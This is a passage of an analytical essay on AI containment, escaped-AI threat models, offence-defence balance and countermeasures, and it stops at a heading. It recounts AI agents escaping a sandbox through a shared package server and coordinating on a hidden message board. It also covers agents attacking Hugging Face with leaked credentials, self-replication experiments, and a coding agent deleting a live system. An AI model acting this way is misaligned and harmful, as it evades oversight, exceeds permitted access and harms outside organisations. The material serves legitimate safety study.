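These findings warrant caution. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could withhold non-public information, and any of them could have left the project silently. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements, such as how hard to push back on redactions. The findings are also dated, because METR assessed the agents of February and March and expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

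### Advantages a lab has and advantages it uses

METR's conclusion assumes that a company makes an effort to look for rogue deployments. Small ones were plausible because nobody might be looking, and large ones were implausible because a company that looked would probably find them. Many of the lab's advantages depend on similar effort, and in 2026 labs often left them unused.

Anthropic had transcripts of Claude's attacks from April onwards, but it found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Until then it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests. It had also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face,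 told Forlini that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

Like the careless lab's failure in the earlier example, a failure of this kind is weak evidence about the AI, and it doesn't show what an attentive organisation could achieve. It also weakens the "all the more so" step in the argument, because a lab that doesn't read its logs isn't really defending from a stronger position. Anthropic noticed the attacks no sooner than the victims might have.

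Sometimes a lab uses one of its advantages and it fails. When an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the company's monitoring raised an alarm about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member responded within three more minutes. An automatic stop should then have ended the training run, but it failed, and staff had to shut the run down manually about two and a half hours after the alarm, Stan reports. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes were expected to pause the activity. The 35 seconds reported in Control Room are counted from the decision to stop, so they would not have solved this on their own. A failure like this is evidence that containment is hard to engineer, even for a company that is trying, and repeated failures after repairs would be much stronger evidence.

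A containment failure would reveal most about the AI if the developer had used all its advantages and they had worked as intended. Defenders outside the lab would then have to assume that the AI could beat careful professionals in an environment those professionals had prepared. The July breakout partly fits this description, because the agents exploited unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had meant to seal. But OpenAI could have stopped them weeks earlier by acting on what its staff had seen. Although the September breakout did far less harm, it is more worrying in one respect, because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its isolation and monitoring.

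## What defenders have and lack in the outside world

A hospital under attack by an external AI cannot read the AI's chain of thought, retrain it or stop it partway through a task. In these respects, premise 1 is right, and the lab is the better place to defend. But the outside world has millions of organisations to the lab's one, along with police forces, software companies and AI systems of its own. Whether their numbers and resources make up for the missing powers depends partly on how much money and effort attack and defence require.

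### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war call this comparison the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to organisations that lag behind in computer security, and describes the balance as how much each side must invest, relative to the other, to win. If an attacker has to spend £10 to overcome every £1 of defence, the balance favours defence, but a rich enough attacker can still win.

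The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that attackers and defenders each have advantages in computer security. An attacker may need only one critical flaw, whereas defenders would have to find and repair every flaw to guarantee security. But an attack usually takes several actions, and each gives defenders a chance to notice it. A company that fixes a software flaw can also send the same patch to millions of machines at almost no extra cost.

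Defenders lack that last advantage in biology. Scientists have to design and test a vaccine, factories have to make billions of doses, and nurses have to inject them one person at a time. Western regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. A pathogen also spreads without further effort from whoever released it. But making one takes physical materials, which gives defenders a chance to intervene. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes AI systems that would compare every order for synthetic DNA with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if they found a match.

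A country could therefore be well defended against hacking and badly defended against disease. If an AI could defeat the world by winning in either domain, then *W* in the threshold model depends on the weaker defence. A breakout is mostly evidence about hacking, so it doesn't help much in estimating *W* for biology.

### What outside defenders have

Defenders outside the lab together own almost all of the world's computing power and money, employ many people, and can work in the open. They can also use AI. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on national AI capability, notes that the abilities that make AI useful to attackers, such as understanding code and searching tirelessly in parallel, are available to defenders too. According to Nouri, banks already use AI to flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system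 found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%.

When defenders fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the patch is protected from attacks that use that flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during an internal hacking test, and that OpenAI was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. A dangerous skill in the lab can therefore strengthen defences outside it, especially if developers give vetted defenders access to the model before everyone else.

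Having many independent defenders also means that repeated attempts can help the defenders, since only one of them needs to notice. In the lab, repetition helped the AI, which needed to escape only once. If an AI attacks 50 organisations and each has a 5% chance of detecting the attack and warning the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. Something like this happened in July, when Hugging Face noticed an attack that OpenAI had not stopped.

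The calculation assumes the organisations are independent. If all 50 rely on the same monitoring product and it has a blind spot, the chance that anyone notices could be close to 5%. The 5% figure is also invented, and organisations like the two that failed to notice Anthropic's models may do worse.

Defenders also have legal powers. Courts can order a hosting company to disconnect a customer, police can seize servers, and banks can freeze accounts. These powers make it harder for an AI to keep money and hardware, but they don't guarantee that defenders can shut down one that has already spread.

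These strengths may help explain why hackers have not yet caused a catastrophe. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, told Computer Weekly that cyberspace has remained a place of "harm, contestation, but not catastrophe". One reason given is that people can normally use advanced code for good as well as harm, so the two offset each other. But the former head thinks AI puts this in question, and worries most about powerful tools reaching new actors.

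### What they lack

An attacker can choose its target and will usually prefer an easy one. Large technology companies invest heavily to stay at the front of computer security, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes, but a small water company can't afford to. Some badly defended organisations used to be safe because they weren't worth the trouble. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), attackers ignored many niche and custom-built systems because breaking into each one took so much manual work. AI agents can now do that work cheaply.

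Repairs are also slow. SecurityBrief UK quotes the NCSC as admitting that many attacks still succeed because of outdated systems and delays in applying updates. These delays matter more than they used to because a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, defenders sometimes have only days to act after a flaw becomes public. Owners of many industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines, cannot patch them within three days. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) therefore recommends that they concentrate on reducing the systems' exposure to the internet.

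Defenders often don't know who is attacking them. They can block hostile traffic without knowing its source, but police need a suspect before they can arrest anyone, and a developer needs to know that its own model is responsible before it can switch it off. Even the engineers training ROME at first mistook its activity for a human intruder's, and a hospital under attack would see much less than they did.

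British and American laws generally forbid private organisations from "hacking back", or breaking into an attacker's server. A hospital that has identified the server therefore has to go to the police, who may then need another country's help. A hostile AI can ignore these rules. Defenders have good reasons to follow them, since a company that attacks the wrong server harms an innocent third party, but following them slows the response.

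Nobody commands all these defenders. The NCSC cannot give orders to the whole of Britain as Anthropic can to its own staff, though it is trying to improve coordination. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a planned system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that individual organisations would keep control of their own agents, which would share information, and that automated systems would block known malicious websites and networks nationwide. The NCSC admits that the plan faces "significant delivery challenges" and depends on help from AI companies and infrastructure providers. Some countries may not be able to build such a system. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that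 high prices, poor infrastructure or another state's export controls could cut defenders off from the best models while their adversaries still use them.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines an argument that defenders with nearly all the resources can win by doing whatever the attacker does. Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, controls 1% of the world's resources, and that humans control the other 99%, split equally among 99 groups. Each group then has as many resources as the AI. If each can also gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans as a whole would expect to keep about 99% of the total.

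The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people don't yet know exactly what they want, whereas the AI may have a fixed goal.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof shows that the first player can do at least as well as the second, without showing how. Similarly, Christiano's assumption is about what strategies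 exist. It doesn't require humans to copy the AI move by move, or guarantee that they will find the right strategy in time.

The argument's most important condition is that people have AI systems that are about as capable as the hostile one and reliably work for them. Otherwise the hostile AI can find strategies that they can't copy, however much money they have. This is why Christiano treats the difficulty of alignment as a main way for the assumption to fail. The two sides must also be competing for shares of a fixed total, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Finally, people must have time to use their resources, which they won't have if the AI wins with a single surprise attack.

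Christiano discusses other ways the assumption could fail. Humans are fragile, since they need food and clean air and an AI doesn't. An AI may also be able to manipulate people more easily than they can manipulate it, and may be more willing to take reckless risks. Fragility can outweigh resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people value their present position at 100, handing the AI a tenth of their resources at 90, and a global disaster at 0. The AI threatens to do something with a 20% chance of causing the disaster. Refusing is worth 80 and giving in is worth 90, so people may give in even though they have far more resources than the AI. They can't make the same threat in return if the AI would lose nothing in the disaster.

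A more ordinary difficulty is that the assumption concerns shares of influence, whereas a hospital's aim is to keep its patients alive. Suppose that defenders have 99 units of resources, the attacker has 1, and 1,000 hospitals each need their own protection. The attacker breaks into a hospital if it uses more resources there than the defenders do. If the defenders divide their resources evenly, each hospital gets about 0.1 units, so the attacker can break into any one of them by using its whole unit there. The defenders can't concentrate their resources because they don't know which hospital the attacker will choose. They could copy the attacker's strategy and break into 99 hospitals, but that wouldn't protect any patients.

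Now suppose that all the hospitals run the same software and one set of repairs protects every copy. The defenders can put all 99 units into that software and have a 99-to-1 resource advantage over the attacker at every hospital. Neither side's resources have changed, but protecting more targets no longer requires more resources.

Defenders can also do fairly well without perfect protection if attacks are risky for the attacker. Suppose every attack succeeds, but after each one defenders have a 5% chance of finding the attacker and stopping it for good. On average, it would attack 20 out of 1,000 hospitals. That would be terrible for the patients, but the other 980 hospitals would still be working. The result would be much worse if each success gave the attacker more resources or made it harder to find.

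Premise 1 therefore holds for a single hospital, which is in a much worse position than OpenAI. But it is doubtful for defenders as a whole, because they can share repairs and survive losses.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

AI could change the balance between attackers and defenders. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects it to help attackers more, at least for now. His main reason, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, is that attackers get a clear signal of success. An exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle that kind of feedback well. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded. Their mistakes also do more damage, because they work on live systems. A failed attack may set the attacker back very little, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed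 to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

Several researchers reach similar conclusions for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that without standard ways to assure the quality of AI tools, defenders struggle to adopt them in sectors where reliability is essential, while attackers face no such constraint. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in apparently helpful repairs. In that research, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences detected only around 62% of the attempts. These figures cover one method of attack, so they don't measure the overall balance between attackers and defenders, but the method is worrying because it exploits the repair process that defenders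 rely on.

The case for defence is strongest in the long run. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, there were similar fears in the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit became widely available. Attackers used them, but defenders also made them part of their normal security testing. The commentary predicts that AI tools will expose some organisations before they can respond, and that defenders will then adopt the tools too.

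In a 2019 analysis that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* draws on, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain how such a reversal could happen. As both sides invest more, the advantage can go first to attackers and later to defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that their target has not repaired. The table shows the expected number of such flaws, first for a target that installs every repair and then for one that installs 60% of them.

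| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the target installs every repair | Usable flaws if it installs 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

In the model, as AI gets better at finding flaws, a well-maintained organisation goes through a dangerous period and comes out safer, while a slow one becomes much less safe and stays that way. The model leaves out the new flaws that software companies add whenever they write code. AI may add more, because it helps people write more software and its own code can contain flaws.

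Events in late 2026 resemble the right-hand column more than defenders would want. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, though Horne expected one. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) adds that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, but that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, leaving less room for error to organisations that neglected the basics.

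So AI currently seems to favour attackers against organisations that are slow to fix flaws, and may in time favour defenders that fix them quickly. The NCSC has also warned that finding flaws is no substitute for fixing them. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's advice that a search can even make an organisation less secure if staff have no process for handling the results.

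### The test on Zero Energy

Even a well-maintained network may not be safe if nobody is watching it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

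*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier simulations, but that network was small and weakly defended and, unlike Zero Energy, had a route in that the designers had planted. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

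Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the result. The network, Zero Energy, had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details but effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

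The test is strong evidence that careful design and automated controls won't reliably stop these models once they have a foothold. It doesn't show how often they could break in from outside, or whether they could avoid detection by people looking for them. In both this test and the July breakout, the AI faced barriers but nobody was responding to what it did, so neither result directly measures an active defence.

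An active defence might have helped a lot. With a median of 15.4 hours, a security team would have had most of a day to notice something and disconnect a machine. But security teams don't always react. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a test in which its specialists broke into an organisation's network. The organisation found evidence of their early activity but did not act promptly, and the specialists went on to compromise several sensitive business systems. In another CISA exercise, the defenders detected nothing during the first phase. The attackers in both exercises were human, and an AI might be easier or harder to detect.

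The models can fail even without a security team to stop them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the most difficult category, "Elite". The institute calls its own results "a floor, not a ceiling" because they show only what the models could do in one environment.

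The price of $168 per attempt may be the most worrying number for the offence-defence balance. An attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000, which many criminal gangs can afford. Criminals can't yet buy those attempts through ordinary access, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whose activity it monitors. If a comparable open-weight model appears, attackers won't need approval, and organisations that still have Zero Energy's weaknesses will have to rely on noticing an intruder in time.

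## Finding and stopping an AI that has spread

An AI that enters a company's network unnoticed could steal data. If it found suitable hardware there, it might also install and run a copy of its own weights, which would be a full escape. Whether failing to contain an AI in the lab implies failing against AI in the wild depends heavily on whether people could remove such copies.

### From a threat model to an experiment

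METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, November 2024) treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. The best models at the time could not yet complete every step this would require.

By May 2026, some AI models could spread to other machines by hacking them, at least when the targets were easy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could break into another machine and start a working copy of a model there. The most successful open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. The researchers also gave this model one instruction on a machine in Canada and left it alone. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India,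 with each new copy attacking the next machine.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but it was copying a Qwen model. Claude's own weights were on Anthropic's servers, out of its reach. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude could spread a model whose weights it already had. An unreleased model would first have to get its own weights out of the lab.

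The researchers also made the task easier than it would be outside the lab. Each target had one simple flaw, suitable chips and no defensive software, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the wild would probably be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

However, a low success rate may not hold an AI back for long. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a 2026 paper, researchers released AI-driven malware that copies itself from one machine into an isolated test network. Its individual attacks were unreliable, but the copies did not depend on any central machine, so they could keep trying difficult targets until an attack worked.

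There is less evidence that an AI would try to spread without instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute saw success on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but reported no spontaneous attempts. Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to give them a reason to do so. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they graded on the topic had conflicting results. A person could also tell an open-weight model to spread, which would give defenders much the same problem as an escape.

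### What a copy needs

An escaped AI would need hardware, money, network access and some way to avoid notice. Each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene.

Large models run on specialised chips called GPUs, and few publicly reachable servers have suitable ones. The smaller Qwen models need only one high-end GPU and could run on the best consumer hardware, but a frontier model may need far more. An AI that rents GPUs must go through a cloud company, which already keeps billing and usage records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses combining these records with customer identity checks to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power. But a customer can split its use among several companies, and the records do not cover privately owned machines. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes an objection that identity checks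 conflict with privacy rules, and questions whether misuse would require enough computing power to stand out.

Renting also costs money. The larger Qwen model in the replication experiment needs two GPUs, which together cost $5–8 an hour. One copy would cost about $44,000–70,000 a year, and a thousand copies $44–70 million. An AI might earn or steal that much, but it would have to keep receiving and making payments, which banks and cloud companies could block. Stolen hardware costs the AI nothing, but the owner may notice it being used.

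A copy with no network access can't spread, earn money or attack anyone at a distance, so defenders can look for suspicious connections and cut them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* that the most reliable place to look is traffic to the companies that run frontier models, because a few cloud providers handle most of the world's advanced AI reasoning. This is convincing for an agent that sends its requests to one of those providers, but less so for an AI that has escaped with its own weights, which could run on private hardware and send no such requests. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

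Hiding is difficult because copying leaves traces, such as very large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scans. But companies that work with AI also move and run large models, so these traces may look normal. An AI could reduce them by doing less, though it would then earn less and do less harm. If it split its copies into separate groups, defenders who found one group might learn little about the others, but each group would need its own hardware and money.

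### Copying against removal

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that support themselves, gives a simple condition for survival. An AI can persist in practice when it creates copies faster than defenders take them down:

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

Suppose 100 copies exist and each makes a new one every 5 days on average. If defenders take *r* days on average to find and remove a copy, the expected number after *t* days is 100 × e<sup>(1/5 − 1/*r*)*t*</sup>. The table shows the result after 30 days. The numbers are invented.

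| Average time to remove a copy | Expected number of copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10 days | About 2,000 |
| 5 days | 100 |
| 4 days | 22 |
| 3 days | 2 |

If defenders remove each copy after 10 days, it will have made two more on average, a reproduction number of 2 in epidemiological terms. Small improvements in detection can therefore determine whether an AI spreads or dies out. Defenders can also slow the copying by fixing the flaws it relies on.

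The real figures may overstate how much faster an AI could spread than companies could detect it. Each replication in the experiment by Air and colleagues took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. But the replication time excludes the search for a suitable machine, which might take much longer. Suitable machines are also limited in number, so growth would slow as the AI used up the easiest targets.

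Removing every copy is much harder than stopping the growth. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, they should expect to miss about 10. If those chances are independent, the probability of finding all 1,000 is only about 0.004%. Like containment in the lab, eradication fails if defenders miss a single copy. Sharing information would help, since what defenders learn from one copy may reveal others that hide in the same way.

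Defenders may not need to find every copy, though. If they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, the AI may remain only a nuisance, like old computer viruses. The danger is greater if a few surviving copies could do catastrophic harm.

### Proposals for detection and response

Defenders can't remove copies of an AI until somebody realises that it is operating outside human control. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety and identified 12 kinds of trace that outsiders might look for. They prioritise conversations that users publish, unexpected connections or copies on cloud systems, and mismatches between what an AI tells its operators and what it does. The specialists thought the most useful behavioural clue was an AI's output, especially when it does far more than a task requires or applies great skill to a trivial goal.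 They considered constant activity at inhuman speed a poor clue because it is easy to imitate.

The same paper warns that an AI might exceed its role inside an institution that deployed it on purpose. It cites a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, told to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent didn't have to copy itself or hide to do this, so the researchers want monitoring to focus first on AI that institutions have already deployed, while the capacity to detect escaped AI is being built. They propose an international network of monitors, independent of AI developers and able to obtain some private data. Nobody has yet tested these methods on a confirmed loss of control, because there hasn't been one by the paper's definition.

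In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher divides the response to such an incident into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. Containment targets the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that an AI needs to operate on a global scale. If officials restore these before neutralising the AI, dormant copies could restart the incident.

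The right measures depend on how the incident began. When AI systems interact too fast for people to follow but are not resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, like those that automatically halt trading in a falling stock market. An AI that works against its operators would adapt to a fixed response, so he recommends measures that become more severe as the danger grows. The first are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, followed by shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. At the highest level, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

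A country could prepare for a shutdown by securing supplies of food and medicine and building backup power. These preparations would reduce the harm from a shutdown, though they would not weaken the AI. Officials might then be willing to order a shutdown earlier, while there were fewer copies of the AI to find.

### Three measures of last resort

If an AI has already spread around the world and threatens catastrophe, isolating a few data centres may not be enough. Vermeer (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures for that case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considers only measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and with global effect.

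The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, and the pulses would produce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At peak strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. The effect on modern electronics is also very uncertain, and only an actual pulse would really test it. Each explosion would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Even if they did not, people might lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI.

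Shutting down the internet would cause less physical damage, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing routes for traffic. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, including many abroad, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- Governments could disable the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
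- People could physically disconnect cables and the sites where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 such sites and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest sites and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest might be enough for an AI.

Any of these would disrupt hospitals, banks and public services. A shutdown would also leave existing copies running, so people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate.

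The third measure is to send specialised AI after the escaped one. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Defenders could run a hunter on whole data centres, while the escaped AI might have to gather hardware from many places. But a hunter independent enough to win might itself be hard to control, and strict limits might cause it to lose. An off switch built into the hunter would help people regain control afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative.

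He concludes that none of the three is reliable, so preventing such a crisis is essential. This is a serious warning about an AI that is already everywhere and can survive without human maintenance. It applies much less to an AI with a few hundred copies, because he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and responses that need long coordination with other countries. He expects local measures to work better and do less damage in less extreme cases.

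### The Robot Insurgency exercise

These measures also depend on officials knowing what they are fighting. RAND explored this in its Robot Insurgency exercise, which it ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Seventeen current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

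In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

The attacker's identity mattered because the best response to one suspect could ruin the response to another. If China was responsible, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, which a country would struggle to get if it had just mobilised against China.

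Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they did not know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down selectively. They wanted secure communications, backup systems, a plan agreed in advance and a private channel to China. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

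Many participants in the exercise thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about how far an AI could spread in reality, because the designers had decided that it would spread everywhere. It is better evidence that people with government experience did not think the United States was ready.

### Whether an escaped AI would fall behind

If defenders never find the last copies, the danger depends partly on whether those copies can keep up with everyone else's AI. There is a good argument that they could not, because an escaped AI would have to find hardware while hiding from people trying to remove it, whereas leading developers have huge data centres and can train better models in the open. If the escaped AI had 1,000 GPUs and a developer had a million, the developer could run about 1,000 copies of a similar model for each copy the AI could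 run. To catch up, the AI would need much more hardware, which would make it easier to find.

Models improve quickly. On the replication test by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. An AI that escaped with the older model's abilities and did not improve would soon face defenders with much stronger tools. It might be able to switch to a better open-weight model, but that model might not share its goals.

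An escaped AI that has fallen behind the best models can still do harm if it can beat the defences of the organisation it attacks, and some hospitals and water companies will be years behind the frontier. Falling behind makes the AI less likely to defeat the world, but it may not protect these organisations.

Another reply is that an escaped AI could start to catch up if governments stopped developers from training stronger models, since it falls behind only while others move ahead. Suppose it has a thousandth of a leading developer's computing power and doubles that fraction every six months during a pause. A six-month pause would bring it only to a five-hundredth, but an open-ended one might last the five years or so it would need to match the developer.

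Governments that could agree on such a pause might also agree to restrict the GPUs available to an escaped AI. That would probably limit its growth, but eliminating it could be harder than pausing AI companies, because hidden copies could run on chips that people around the world already own, while a pause applies to a few developers with known staff and large buildings. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, thought the danger serious enough to make a nonproliferation treaty an early priority. A treaty would be most useful before an escape, because afterwards governments would have to find the existing copies as well as prevent new ones.

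## The containment failures of 2026

The July incident is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether failing to contain an AI in the lab implies failing against it in the wild. Within a few days, the same AI agents faced OpenAI, the developer that meant to confine them, and Hugging Face, an outside company that did not know they existed. OpenAI failed to confine them, so if the implication holds, Hugging Face should have failed too. The agents did get deep into Hugging Face's systems, which was a failure in one sense, but the company found and removed them before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone.

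### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The agents first looked for a way out because they had tasks they could not do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to get out through Artifactory, OpenAI's program for supplying agents with software packages, and failed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but it had given them a shared login for the server, so they could leave notes there without breaking into anything. More agents found the notes and added their own, and they came to use the server as a message board.

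By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Staff then found the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They later rebuilt the server. This also wiped the message board, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the wipe as a side effect. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found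 another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

From then on, events at the two companies overlapped.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | An agent posts 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, found online, to the message board | |
| 11 July | | Agents run their own commands on a server for the first time |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines |
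| 13 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff link their agents to the intrusion and tell Hugging Face | |

OpenAI knew little at the time. According to the entry for 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face to say it might be a victim, a day after Hugging Face had described an attack by an unknown AI.

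Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the roughly 1,200 that communicated and the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority. But of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

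### Hugging Face's defence

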